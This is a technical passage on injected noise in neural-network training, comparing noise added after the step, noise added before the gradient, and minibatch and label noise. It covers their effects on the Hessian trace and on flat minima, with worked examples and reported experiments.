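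The drift coefficient must be ¼. Along the floor, the random walk alone would increase the average size of the imbalance, because the curve x₁x₂ = 1 bends. A drift with coefficient ¼ cancels this increase exactly. A coefficient of ½ would make the average size shrink, which contradicts the direct calculation.

The finite step size shrinks the average imbalance slightly, by a fraction of about ησ² per step. Noise added before the gradient is computed shrinks it four times as fast. The more important difference is that the imbalance spreads out. Each perturbation changes it by about 2x₁ξ₁ − 2x₂ξ₂, which has variance 4σ²(x₁² + x₂²), or 2σ² times the trace, so it spreads fastest where the valley is sharpest.

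If many runs start at the flattest minimum, (1, 1), with σ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, then after 10,000 steps the imbalance has a standard deviation of about 3, and the average trace along the valley has risen from 4 to about 7. If the noise were instead added before computing the gradient, the runs would still be close to (1, 1).

When runs start from (10, 0.1), where the imbalance is about 100, the average imbalance hardly changes, but individual runs end up far apart. After 500,000 steps, roughly 40% of them have passed through the flattest minimum at least once. The others have moved far enough towards sharper minima to keep the average close to 100. The trace at a minimum with imbalance Δ is 2√(Δ² + 4), which is convex in Δ, so spreading the imbalance around a fixed average can only raise the average trace.

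The drift in this example is too weak to matter. At (10, 0.1), ln det₊H changes at a rate of about 0.2 along the floor, so the drift would overtake the random walk only after a distance of about 20, and the flattest minimum is about 9 away.

Waiting longer does not help either, because the weights have no long-run distribution to settle into. The density of the imbalance Δ would have to be proportional to 1/√(Δ² + 4), but the integral of this function is infinite, since each tenfold range of imbalances, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, adds about the same amount.

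### When the drift itself leads to sharper minima

With more weights, the drift can dominate and still lead away from a low trace, as it does for the matrix factorisation loss ½‖xyᵀ − M‖² from the previous section. The vectors x and y have p and q entries, and M has rank one and size 1, so every minimum has ‖x‖‖y‖ = 1. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance ‖x‖² − ‖y‖². Noise added after each step increases the average of ‖x‖² by pσ² and the average of ‖y‖² by qσ², so the imbalance changes by (p − q)σ² per step on average.

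For p = 20 and q = 30, that is a steady movement of −10σ² per step. Suppose training starts at a balanced solution and runs for a million steps with σ = 0.001 and η = 0.001. The average imbalance is then about −10. At the minimum with this imbalance:

| | Balanced start | Imbalance −10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ‖x‖² | 1 | 0.099 |
| ‖y‖² | 1 | 10.1 |
| Trace | 50 | 205 |
| Pseudo-determinant | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

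The pseudo-determinant falls by a factor of two billion while the trace quadruples. Of the 49 curved directions, 29 have curvature ‖x‖², 19 have curvature ‖y‖², and one has curvature ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². Making x shorter and y longer lowers the curvature in the 29 directions and raises it in the 19, by a factor of about ten in each. The pseudo-determinant is the product of the curvatures, so it falls because more directions get flatter than steeper. The trace is their sum, which rises because the 19 steep directions dominate it.

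On the way, the weights pass the flattest solution, whose trace is 49.0, and keep going. Isotropic noise before the gradient would stop there.

### The widening valley

The clearest case of the random walk raising the trace is a loss that Orvieto and colleagues call the widening valley:

L(u, v) = ½v²‖u‖²

Here u is a vector of d weights and v is a single weight. The points with v = 0 form a valley of minima with d flat directions and one curved direction, which has curvature ‖u‖². The trace and pseudo-determinant of the Hessian at these minima are therefore both ‖u‖², and the valley gets wider as u gets shorter. Plain gradient descent stops at the first minimum it reaches.

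Orvieto and colleagues motivate this loss with a linear network that has a single hidden neuron and receives d inputs unrelated to the target. The vector u holds the weights on those inputs, and these weights should ideally be zero. The analogy is loose because, if the network also has useful inputs, v can't be zero at a good solution, and then the loss itself shrinks the unwanted weights.

Now add noise after each step. The gradient with respect to u is v²u, so a gradient step multiplies u by 1 − ηv² and lowers ‖u‖² by about 2ηv²‖u‖². On average v² is σ²/(2η‖u‖²), which makes the reduction σ² per step. The noise, meanwhile, adds σ² for each of the d entries of u. The result is

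average change in ‖u‖² per step ≈ (d − 1)σ²

The drift towards flatter minima cancels only one of the d contributions from the random walk. In d dimensions, nearly all directions lead away from the origin.

Noise before the gradient adds nothing directly to u. It evaluates v²u at a point where v has been shifted by a perturbation of variance σ², so each step shrinks u by a fraction of about ησ² and ‖u‖² by about 2ησ². For d = 100, σ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and a starting value of ‖u‖² = 100:

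| Placement | Average change in ‖u‖² per step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise after the step | +0.99 | Doubles in about 100 steps |
| Noise before the gradient | −0.002 at the start | Halves in about 35,000 steps |

The two methods use the same perturbations and differ only in whether each one stays in the weights.

Theorem 3.1 of Orvieto and colleagues makes this comparison rigorous. Training starts on the floor with ‖u₀‖² = D, where D is large, and the theorem determines through which end the weights leave the range αD < ‖u‖² < D/α, for a fixed α between 0 and 1. The conditions are:

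- Each entry of the noise is +σ or −σ with equal probability.
- σ² is at most the smaller of α³D/2 and D/(8α).
- The step size is η = α/(2D), which keeps gradient descent stable throughout the range.

When independent noise is added after each step, the long-run average of ‖u‖² is at least D/α if d is at least 2/α². With anticorrelated noise, the average is at most αD for any d, provided that σ² is also at most αD/(2d). This extra condition is needed because the recorded weights still include the latest perturbation, whose squared length alone contributes dσ² to the average.

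For example, if D = 100 and α = 0.1, the range is 10 to 1,000, the step size is 0.0005, and the first result needs at least 200 flat directions. This requirement seems to be a limitation of the proof, because by the calculation above, ‖u‖² grows on average whenever d is at least 2. A corollary restates the theorem in terms of the trace. For small α, the average trace ends at no more than 16αD with anticorrelated noise, and at no less than D/α with noise added after the step.

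Simulations agree with the theorem. For d = 100 and α = 0.25, Orvieto and colleagues found that ‖u‖² rose above D/α with independent noise and fell below αD with anticorrelated noise.

Perturbing v alone would lead to a wide minimum with any kind of noise. Without perturbations in u there is no random walk, and only the reduction of σ² per step remains. In the numerical example, that would take ‖u‖² from 100 to around 50 in about 5,000 steps, seven times faster than with noise added before the gradient is computed. But which weight to perturb isn't known in advance.

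### When the trace falls instead

Noise after the step can also lower the trace. For a valley with a straight floor, combining the random walk and the drift gives

average change in the trace per step = σ²·(½∇²Tr H − ¼∇ln det₊H · ∇Tr H)

where the derivatives are taken along the floor and ∇² is the sum of the second derivatives. The first term comes from the random walk and is positive when the valley gets steeper in most directions. The second comes from the drift. Both are proportional to σ², and η does not appear, so tuning either one changes the speed but not the sign, as long as the weights stay near the floor.

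Suppose the widening valley has m weights in v instead of one, so that its loss is ½‖v‖²‖u‖². Each of the m curved directions then reduces ‖u‖² by an average of σ² per step, so the average change in ‖u‖² becomes (d − m)σ² per step. If there are more curved directions than flat ones (m > d), ‖u‖² shrinks and so does the trace.

This doesn't last forever, because the loss has a second valley at u = 0, which crosses the first at the origin. In the second valley, v has the flat directions instead of u, and ‖v‖² grows by (m − d)σ² per step on average. The weights end up in whichever valley has more dimensions, and the trace rises again.

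If the loss eventually rises in every direction along the valley floor, the random walk can't spread forever, and the distribution of the weights settles to the density (det₊H)^(−½). Whether this favours flat minima depends on how much of the floor lies at each level of sharpness. Suppose a wall keeps ‖u‖² in the original widening valley below some maximum. With d = 2, the weights spend about 71% of their time at traces below half the maximum, compared with 50% under a uniform density. With d = 100, the share is about 10⁻¹⁵, because almost all the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is near its surface.

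The preference for flatter minima has a much larger effect when many directions flatten together along a short floor. Suppose the floor is a segment of length 1, and ten curvatures each fall exponentially by a factor of four from one end to the other. In the long run, the density at the flat end is 1,024 times the density at the sharp end, the same ratio as between the two separate basins considered earlier. Because there is no barrier along the floor, the drift covers the segment in about 2,900 steps with σ = 0.01, whereas crossing the barrier between those basins took billions of steps.

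**Weight decay.** Weight decay adds (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which pulls all weights towards zero. In the widening valley it lowers ‖u‖² by about 2ημ‖u‖² per step. This balances the growth from the noise when

‖u‖² ≈ (d − 1)σ²/(2ημ)

For d = 100, σ = 0.01, η = 0.001 and μ = 0.1, the balance is at about 50, so a run that starts at 100 moves to flatter minima. Weight decay causes this move, and without the noise it would shrink u to zero. Increasing σ to 0.1 would raise the balance to about 5,000.

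In that last case the step size limits how large ‖u‖² can grow. Gradient descent with η = 0.001 is unstable at curvatures above 2,000. As ‖u‖² approaches this value, v fluctuates more widely, and each gradient step shrinks u by more. Slightly below 2,000, the shrinkage should cancel the growth from the noise. A larger step size would then lead to flatter minima, but because of instability rather than the drift.

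### Which placement acts faster

Comparisons of speed depend on whether the learning rate η multiplies the noise. The table shows the scale of movement along the valley floor, omitting factors that depend on the valley. In the second row, s is the standard deviation of the noise added to the gradient, so the perturbation of the weights has standard deviation σ = ηs.

| Noise | Movement per step | Steps needed for η = 0.001 and σ or s = 0.1 | Effect of halving η |
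| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the step, size σ | σ² | 100 | No change |
| After the step, added to the gradient, size s | η²s² | 100 million | Four times as many steps |
| Before the gradient, size σ | ησ² | 100,000 | Twice as many steps |

Shalova and colleagues compare the last two rows and classify noise after the step as the slower kind. This noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, so nothing happens on the timescale of 1/(ησ²) steps, on which the trace penalty acts. Orvieto and colleagues don't multiply the noise by η, so they compare the first row with the third, where noise after the step is faster by a factor of 1/η. The two papers can seem to contradict each other if the reader overlooks this difference in scaling, but they are consistent.

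The convention also determines what happens as the step size shrinks. If s is fixed, the temperature falls with η, so the weights stay ever closer to the floor. Li and colleagues prove their theorem in this setting. If σ is fixed, the temperature rises until the weights leave the valley and none of the formulas above apply. The weights stay near the floor only if σ² shrinks faster than η.

With s fixed, Li and colleagues estimate that the time to cross to another basin is exponential in 1/η, while movement along the floor takes on the order of 1/η² steps. For η = 0.01 and s = 1, the floor movement takes on the order of 10,000 steps. A barrier of height 0.25 is 50 times the temperature of 0.005, so the exponential factor in the crossing time is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

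## How does isotropic noise differ from the noise of stochastic gradient descent?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is noisy even without added noise, because it computes each gradient on a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples. Like noise added after the step, this noise averages to zero and stays in the weights. But it isn't isotropic. It tends to be strongest where the loss is steepest, it depends on how badly the model fits each example, and it vanishes where the model fits them all.

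### Where minibatch noise comes from

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i. For minibatches of B examples, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the covariance of the gradient noise as

Σ ≈ (1/B) · (average of gᵢgᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ)

where the average runs over all d training examples. The rank of this matrix can't exceed d. In a network with a million weights and ten thousand examples, minibatch noise therefore has no component in at least 990,000 directions, while isotropic noise acts in all of them.

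For squared loss, gᵢ is eᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the model's error on the example. Near a minimum, ∇L is negligible, which leaves

Σ ≈ (1/B) · average of eᵢ²∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The Hessian of a well-fitted model is the same average without the factor eᵢ². So if all the errors have about the same size e, Σ ≈ (e²/B)·H, and the noise variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature. If all the errors are zero, there is no noise.

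For cross-entropy, Zhu and colleagues rely on the identity from the section on the trace, that the Hessian equals the average of ggᵀ if the model's predictions match the true distribution of the data. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object that this condition fails in practice. The training labels are fixed, so a match would require the model to give every correct label a probability of exactly 1, which takes infinitely large weights. They also point out that H and Σ have different units. Doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples Σ, so no universal constant can relate the two.

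In single fully connected layers, the measured variance of the SGD noise grew as a power of the curvature along the 1,000 directions with the highest curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared loss and about 1.4 for cross-entropy. At 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance. For isotropic noise, the exponent would be 0.

Their explanation is that Σ depends on the average of the examples' squared Hessians, while H is the average of the Hessians themselves. If no example has negative curvature, the average square lies between the square of the average and the average times the largest curvature of any example, which keeps the exponent between 1 and 2. With cross-entropy, the examples with the highest curvature also align most closely with the network's steepest directions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each example's largest eigenvalue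 with the mean value, the exponent fell towards 1, but the same change made little difference for squared loss. The exponent varies between layers, so a whole network need not follow a single power law.

### How fast noise raises the loss

Zhu and colleagues use Tr(HΣ) as an indicator of how quickly noise drives the weights out of a minimum. It equals twice the average rise in the loss from one perturbation at the minimum. For isotropic noise, Σ = σ²I, so the indicator is σ²·Tr H.

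To compare the shapes of different noises rather than their strengths, they keep the total variance Tr Σ fixed. Noise proportional to the Hessian then has a higher indicator than isotropic noise by a factor of

n·Tr(H²)/(Tr H)²

where n is the number of weights. For the earlier example of a minimum with 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, this factor is 1, so the shape makes no difference. For the one with a single eigenvalue of 100, it is 1,000, because isotropic noise mostly misses the one steep direction.

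The indicator describes only the first moments, before the gradient starts to pull the weights back. For a quadratic basin, Zhu and colleagues also give the average rise after any time t, with Σ as the noise covariance per unit of time:

¼Tr((I − e^(−2Ht))Σ)

After a long time, every curved direction contributes a quarter of the noise variance along it, however steep it is, and flat directions contribute nothing. Minibatch noise therefore has a lasting advantage because it puts little of its variance in flat directions. Its preference for the steepest directions matters only early on.

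Their main experiment used an image classifier small enough to compute its Hessian, with 11,330 weights. The training set had 1,200 pictures of clothing, 200 of them with random labels. Gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy after 3,000 steps, at a minimum where the 140th largest eigenvalue was only about 1% of the largest. Zhu and colleagues then continued from this minimum with different kinds of noise:

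| Noise | Left the sharp minimum? |
| --- | --- |
| SGD with batches of 20 | Yes |
| Artificial noise along the 20 leading directions of the SGD noise | Yes |
| Artificial noise along the steepest direction only | Yes |
| Isotropic, with the same total variance as SGD | No |
| Isotropic, with the best strength from a search | No |
| SGD's variance in each weight, without correlations between weights | No |

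The noise in the last row also differs in strength from weight to weight, but that wasn't enough. SGD noise aligns with the steep directions because it is correlated between weights, and those directions are rarely parallel to a single weight's axis.

The runs that left ended at flatter minima, as measured by the average rise in the loss under random perturbations with σ = 0.01. For small noise, this rise is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. During the SGD run, Tr(HΣ) fell by a factor of about ten million, so the noise became very unlikely to drive the weights out again. An 11-layer image classifier with 9.75 million weights gave consistent results. In all these tests, the isotropic noise was added after the gradient step, so they don't compare SGD with isotropic noise added before the gradient is computed.

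### A stronger preference between basins

By Kramers' law, gradient descent with isotropic noise takes only twice as long to leave a minimum with a quarter of the curvature in one direction, if the barrier is the same. By contrast, SGD favours flat minima exponentially, according to the full title of *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020).

A simplified calculation shows where an exponential preference can come from. Suppose the gradient noise has variance cλ along the escape direction, where λ is the curvature at the starting minimum. The temperature is then T = ηcλ/2, so it is lower at flatter minima, and the factor exp(ΔL/T) in the crossing time becomes

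exp(2ΔL/(ηcλ))

A barrier that is 5T high at the sharp minimum is 20T high at a minimum with a quarter of the curvature. This multiplies the time needed to leave the flatter minimum by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, in addition to the factor of two from before.

This calculation holds the temperature constant on the way up the barrier, although both the curvature and the model's errors change there. Li and colleagues call the derivation in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* heuristic. With the exponents measured for cross-entropy, the preference would be stronger, because the temperature would fall even faster than the curvature.

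### Label noise and the drift towards a lower trace

Within a valley, the noise is easier to analyse if it doesn't vanish at a perfect fit. Label noise has this property. At every step, it adds a fresh random error of +δ or −δ to the training target. With one example per step and a loss of ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the gradient noise on the valley floor has covariance

Σ = δ²H

This is the earlier formula for minibatch noise with every error of size δ. Moving along the floor doesn't change the outputs on the training examples, so each ∇f(xᵢ) is perpendicular to the floor. The noise therefore has no component along the floor and causes no random walk there.

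The drift remains. For weight noise of variance σ² across a direction of curvature λ, the previous section derived an average movement of −(σ²/4)·λ′/λ per step. Label noise has σ² = η²δ²λ in that direction, so λ cancels:

average drift per step = −(η²δ²/4)·λ′

Summed over the curved directions, the drift is −(η²δ²/4)·∇Tr H, taken along the floor. The gradient pulls the weights back more strongly in steep directions, but the noise there is stronger by the same factor, so the fluctuations have the same size in every curved direction. Isotropic noise added before the gradient is computed also perturbs every curved direction equally. For small steps, label noise therefore causes the same drift as this isotropic noise with σ = δ√(η/2). With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, σ ≈ 0.0022.

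By the same calculation, if the noise variance across the valley is proportional to λ^γ, the drift lowers the sum of λ^γ over the curved directions. This sum is the trace when γ = 1. When γ = 0, the drift instead lowers the logarithm of the pseudo-determinant. While it persists, minibatch noise with γ = 1.4 would weight the steepest directions more heavily than the trace does.

In the two-weight example, the effect of label noise is easy to follow exactly. Each step multiplies the imbalance x₁² − x₂² by

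1 − 4η²r²

where r is the difference between x₁x₂ and the noisy target. On the valley floor r² = δ² whichever sign the noise has, so every step shrinks the imbalance. With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, it halves in about 17 million steps. That is a thousand times as long as with noise before the gradient at σ = 0.1.

The theory of label noise developed in stages. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes how label noise keeps the weights fluctuating across the valley, over distances of order √η, and how these fluctuations produce the drift. According to Li and colleagues, that analysis is valid for about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the weights move by about η^(0.4). For η = 0.001, that is 63,000 steps and a distance of 0.06. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) combines many such stretches to prove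 that training reaches an approximately stationary point of the penalised loss. Li and colleagues cover the full η^(−2) steps that the drift takes, or a million for η = 0.001, and prove that the path converges to a deterministic descent of the trace along the valley floor as η shrinks.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, can speed up this slow drift. In *Flatter, Faster*, Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022) estimate that a momentum of β multiplies the time the drift takes by (1 − β)², so β = 0.9 makes it about 100 times faster. But the fluctuations across the valley take on the order of 1/(1 − β) steps to settle, and with too much momentum this settling time limits the speed. The best momentum has 1 − β proportional to η^(2/3).

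*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* also tests the drift in classifiers. Training started from solutions with 100% training accuracy but poor test accuracy, which were either found by full-batch gradient descent or made deliberately bad. Labels were then flipped at random with probability 0.2, and SGD moved to flatter solutions from both kinds of start. Test accuracy rose to that of ordinary SGD from the full-batch solution, and to within 1% of it from the deliberately bad one.

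### A regression problem where the noise decides the answer

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, compare label noise with isotropic noise in a model whose prediction is the sum of vₖ²xₖ over its inputs xₖ. The squares vₖ² are the model's coefficients. Only r of the true coefficients are 1, and the rest are 0. Many other solutions also fit the data because there are far fewer examples than coefficients.

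On the valley floor, the trace of the Hessian is approximately twice the sum of the coefficients, because the inputs have variance 1 and the loss has a factor of ¼. Penalising that sum is a standard way to find solutions with few non-zero coefficients, so lowering the trace leads towards the true solution.

HaoChen and colleagues prove that SGD with strong enough label noise recovers the true coefficients with probability at least 0.9, however large the starting weights are. It needs on the order of r² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and a learning rate that falls in three stages. Li and colleagues reduce this to on the order of r·ln n examples, where n is the number of coefficients, using a constant learning rate and a model that also allows negative coefficients. Gradient descent from very large starting weights needs a number of examples proportional to n. With 100 examples and 10,000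 coefficients, the expected squared error of gradient descent is at least 99% of the error of a model that always predicts zero.

Isotropic noise added after the step fails to recover the true coefficients even when they are all zero. HaoChen and colleagues show that if the number of examples is at most a third of the number of coefficients, then with high probability over the data, exp(−L/T) has an infinite integral at every temperature T. The weights therefore have no long-run distribution, as in the two-weight example. The true solution is the flattest, but a vast set of other solutions is only slightly sharper, and the volume of that set outweighs the difference in flatness.

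The difference shows up even in a single weight that starts at 1 and is moved only by noise. In this model, the label noise on each weight is proportional to the weight, so a step multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9, while isotropic noise adds or subtracts 0.1. The average stays at 1 in both cases. After 1,000 steps, isotropic noise has spread the weights out with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Label noise weakens near zero, so a weight that gets close to zero tends to stay there. The typical weight under label noise is therefore about 0.007, and only a few very large values keep the average at 1.

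HaoChen and colleagues found a similar difference in a 19-layer image classifier trained with large batches. Label noise improved the validation error by around 15%, matching small-batch training, while isotropic noise at its best strength improved it by around 2%.

Both the theorem and the experiment add isotropic noise after the gradient step. If the noise were added to the weights before the gradient is computed, it would penalise the trace of the Hessian and should favour the same sparse solutions as label noise. The failure therefore comes from when the noise is added as well as from its shape.

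### Does SGD seek flat minima?

Ordinary minibatch noise vanishes wherever the model fits every example, so the results for label noise don't establish researchers' common claim that SGD tends to reach flat minima when the noise comes from minibatches.

Shalova and colleagues prove this. Minibatch noise causes no movement along the valley in 1/(ησ²) steps, which is how long movement takes with noise added before the gradient is computed, or in 1/(η²σ²) steps, which is how long it takes with label noise. (The proof uses a variant of SGD that includes each example in the batch independently of the others.) Combining minibatches with label noise or with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not change the form of the trace penalty or dropout penalty.

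The theorem assumes a perfect fit, so it doesn't contradict the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. Their classifier's training loss was close to zero but not exactly zero, so some minibatch noise remained.

SGD's noise can also persist at a minimum when training labels contradict each other. Suppose the two-weight model has two training examples, both with input 1, but with targets 1.1 and 0.9. The best product is still x₁x₂ = 1, and full-batch gradient descent stops when it gets there. SGD that picks one example at random per step gets a target of 1 ± 0.1, which is label noise with δ = 0.1, so it drifts to the flattest minimum. If both targets were 1, SGD would also stop on reaching x₁x₂ = 1.

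With more than one output, such noise can make the solution sharper. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, study linear networks with several layers, whose labels contain noise that the network can't fit. They use an earlier result that SGD with a small step size approximately minimises

L + (η/4) · average of ‖minibatch gradient‖²

Among the minima of L, the noise of stochastic gradient descent favours the one where the minibatch gradients fluctuate least. This minimum also has the lowest Hessian trace if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across the outputs. Otherwise, a different minimum may have the lowest trace, because the trace weights all outputs equally, while the gradient fluctuations give more weight to outputs with noisier labels.

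The smallest case is a two-layer network that has to copy two inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. The table applies the formula of Xu and colleagues to it:

| Ratio of the label noise (standard deviations) | Trace at the least fluctuating minimum | Lowest possible trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 100 | 146 | 8 |

The gradient for a last-layer weight is the error at its output times the activity of its hidden unit. The noisy output's errors therefore multiply the activity of every hidden unit, including the one that serves only the quiet output. Shrinking that unit's activity reduces the gradient's fluctuation, but its outgoing weight must then grow to compensate. At a noise ratio of 10, the quiet signal passes through weights of 0.375 and 2.67, whereas both weights are 1 in the flattest solution.

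Earlier theories of label noise missed this effect because they considered only models with a single output, and the effect requires inequality between outputs. Isotropic noise added before computing the gradient wouldn't cause it, since the strength of that noise doesn't depend on the labels and it always penalizes the trace of the Hessian.

In this model, the final sharpness doesn't depend on the starting weights. A run that starts flatter than this level becomes sharper, and one that starts sharper becomes flatter, so the direction of change during training isn't evidence of a general tendency toward flatness or sharpness.

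Xu and colleagues also found the predicted sharpening in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. The final trace rose as the label noise became more unequal. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the rise, which points to minibatch noise as its cause. They suggest that unequal label noise may also sharpen language models, because common words such as "the" are much more predictable than nouns and verbs. Their solution describes where training should end when steps are small, but not the path or how long it takes. At very unequal noise levels, the measured sharpness levelled off, which they attribute to runs that were too short.

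## What has been measured in neural networks?

In image classifiers, anticorrelated noise led to flatter minima than independent noise added after each step, as the theory predicts. Adding noise before computing the gradient also tends to lower the trace of the Hessian, but experiments up to 2024 often found little gain in test accuracy. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found clearer gains in some settings, and showed that the results depend strongly on the strength of the noise.

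### Independent and anticorrelated noise in the same network

Orvieto and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2022. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. To reduce minibatch noise, which would have confounded the comparison, they used batches of 7,500 images, the most their five GPUs could hold. They set the step size to 0.05 and the momentum to 0.9, and injected Gaussian noise.

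With such large batches, one pass through the data (an epoch) takes only seven steps, so 250 epochs take about 1,750. Over that many steps, independent noise moves the weights by about 42σ along each flat direction, while the anticorrelated perturbations move them by only about 1.4σ.

They switched the noise off after 250 epochs and let the optimiser settle before measuring accuracy and the Hessian's trace. With σ = 0.01, a single perturbation of 11 million weights has a length of about 33, so the Hessian at the perturbed weights can differ greatly from the Hessian at the nearby minimum.

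This procedure assumes that the noiseless phase changes the trace very little. That is reasonable for small steps, because plain gradient descent hardly moves along the valley floor, but gradient descent with large steps can reduce sharpness by itself. This effect is a less likely explanation for the differences between the runs with and without injected noise, because they all used the same step size.

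Averaged over three runs, anticorrelated noise led to a lower trace and a higher test accuracy than either independent noise or no noise. It also overtook ordinary SGD with batches of 128, which had been ahead early in training. Orvieto and colleagues tried other values of σ for independent noise, but none did as well as anticorrelated noise. They present these results as curves, without a table of final values.

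In another experiment, they ran large-batch gradient descent without noise for 75 epochs, until it had converged to a sharp minimum, and then added noise. Training immediately became unstable, and the weights probably switched between minima several times. Training recovered much better with anticorrelated noise than with independent noise, and its final accuracy was close to that of SGD run without the noiseless phase.

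In this experiment, the runs with both kinds of noise started from a converged solution, so differences early in training can't explain their different results. But the weights appeared to jump between minima, while the theory describes a slow drift. The experiment supports the claim that anticorrelated noise can move the weights out of a sharp minimum, but it gives less evidence about how they leave.

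Orvieto and colleagues also added anticorrelated noise to minibatch SGD, with batch sizes of 128 and 1,024. The added noise helped more at 1,024. They argue that minibatch noise is already strong at 128 and masks the effect of the injected noise.

Batch normalisation makes the size of the drop in the trace hard to interpret, because larger weights in the normalised layers lower the trace without changing any predictions. A penalty on the trace therefore encourages these weights to grow. Independent noise also makes them grow, through the random walk, so growth alone doesn't obviously explain why anticorrelated noise did better. The difference in test accuracy shows that the networks computed different functions.

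### Noise before the gradient in fine-tuning

The 2024 version of *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, by Zhang, Li and Ju, tests noise before the gradient on networks that have already learned from other images. The experiments fine-tuned a 34-layer classifier, ResNet-34, on pictures of aircraft, indoor scenes and retinas. The noise had a standard deviation between 0.008 and 0.012, chosen on validation data. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs:

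| Training method | Aircraft | Indoor scenes | Retinas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 59.8% | 76.0% | 61.7% |
| Gaussian noise before the gradient | 60.4% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| Two-sided Gaussian noise | 62.3% | 77.4% | 66.6% |

Plain noise raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. Noise from a Laplace or uniform distribution gave almost the same results. This fits the theory, in which the trace penalty depends on the noise's variance, not the shape of its distribution. Binomial noise reduced accuracy on aircraft to 11.3%, which the trace penalty can't explain.

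Zhang, Li and Ju compared plain noise with a two-sided method, which averages the gradients at w + ξ and w − ξ. To control for the two-sided method's extra computation, they gave plain noise two independent perturbations per step. The two-sided method still had a 3.6% higher test accuracy on average. In their comparison of the two methods, it also ended with a 10.6% lower Hessian trace.

A wider comparison covered six datasets and three versions of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss most. The table shows the lowest trace that any of these SAM versions reached:

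| Dataset | Trace, SGD | Trace, best SAM version | Trace, two-sided noise | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, two-sided noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,128 | 2,352 | 1,728 | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13,188 | 7,382 | 5,244 | 82.8% | 84.9% |
| Aircraft | 5,471 | 4,298 | 3,678 | 60.5% | 63.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 3,674 | 3,174 | 2,958 | 80.0% | 78.1% |
| Indoor scenes | 3,629 | 3,014 | 2,737 | 76.7% | 78.2% |
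| Retinas | 28,607 | 12,068 | 10,970 | 62.2% | 67.0% |

Zhang, Li and Ju report that their method reduces the trace of the Hessian by an average of 15.8% relative to the best SAM version on each dataset. The average reduction relative to SGD is about 43%. Accuracy rose on five of the six datasets, but on Caltech-256, SGD had both the highest trace and the highest accuracy.

Plain noise also lowered the trace of the Hessian. In the training curves for one image dataset and one text dataset, the trace ended lower than with SGD but higher than with the two-sided method. So the predicted effect on the trace appeared in these networks, even though plain noise barely improved accuracy.

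### Too much variance in each step

Zhang, Li and Ju blame the randomness of single perturbations. In a single step, the random term Hξ is usually much larger than the gradient of the trace penalty, as in the two-weight example. Weaker noise makes Hξ relatively larger still, because Hξ shrinks in proportion to σ while the penalty's gradient shrinks in proportion to σ². Two-sided noise cancels Hξ exactly, whereas averaging two independent perturbations only halves its variance.

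This explanation is incomplete, since plain and two-sided noise have the same average step, and on a valley floor with small steps Hξ doesn't disturb the drift. The variance must therefore matter because, in real training, the steps are large, the runs are short, and for much of the time the network hasn't fitted all the data.

There is also little reason to assume that fine-tuning lasts long enough for the drift to finish. The aircraft dataset has 3,334 training images, so with batches of 32, even 60 epochs take only about 6,300 steps. With σ = 0.01 and η = 0.005, the highest step size that Zhang, Li and Ju tried in a separate test, the imbalance in the two-weight example would shrink by about 1% in that time. This figure doesn't apply directly to the networks, whose traces are in the thousands and can change much faster. However, slow drift can't explain the advantage of two-sided noise,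 because it would slow both methods equally.

### Variance explosion in wide networks

*Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto et al., 2023) showed that the trace formula also stops describing the noise when a network is wide enough. The simplest case is a linear network with one input fixed at 1, one output and h hidden units. Its output is the sum of aₖbₖ, where aₖ is the weight into unit k and bₖ is the weight out of it. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error.

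Perturbing aₖ by ξₖ and bₖ by ζₖ changes the output by

Σ (aₖζₖ + bₖξₖ) + Σ ξₖζₖ

The first sum produces the trace penalty. The second multiplies one perturbation by another, and it has one such product for every hidden unit. At a minimum, the average rise in the loss is therefore

(σ²/2)(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) + (σ⁴/2)h

With a single hidden unit, the last term is the same harmless constant as in the two-weight example, apart from the factor ½. In a wide network, it can be much larger than the trace penalty. If a and b both have length 1 and σ = 0.1, the trace penalty is 0.01 at any width, while the last term is 0.0025 for 50 hidden units and 0.25 for 5,000.

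The last term doesn't depend on the weights in this model, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged. But individual gradients become very noisy. At 5,000 hidden units, the mean squared length of the gradient at the perturbed weights is about 53, although the gradient at the minimum is zero.

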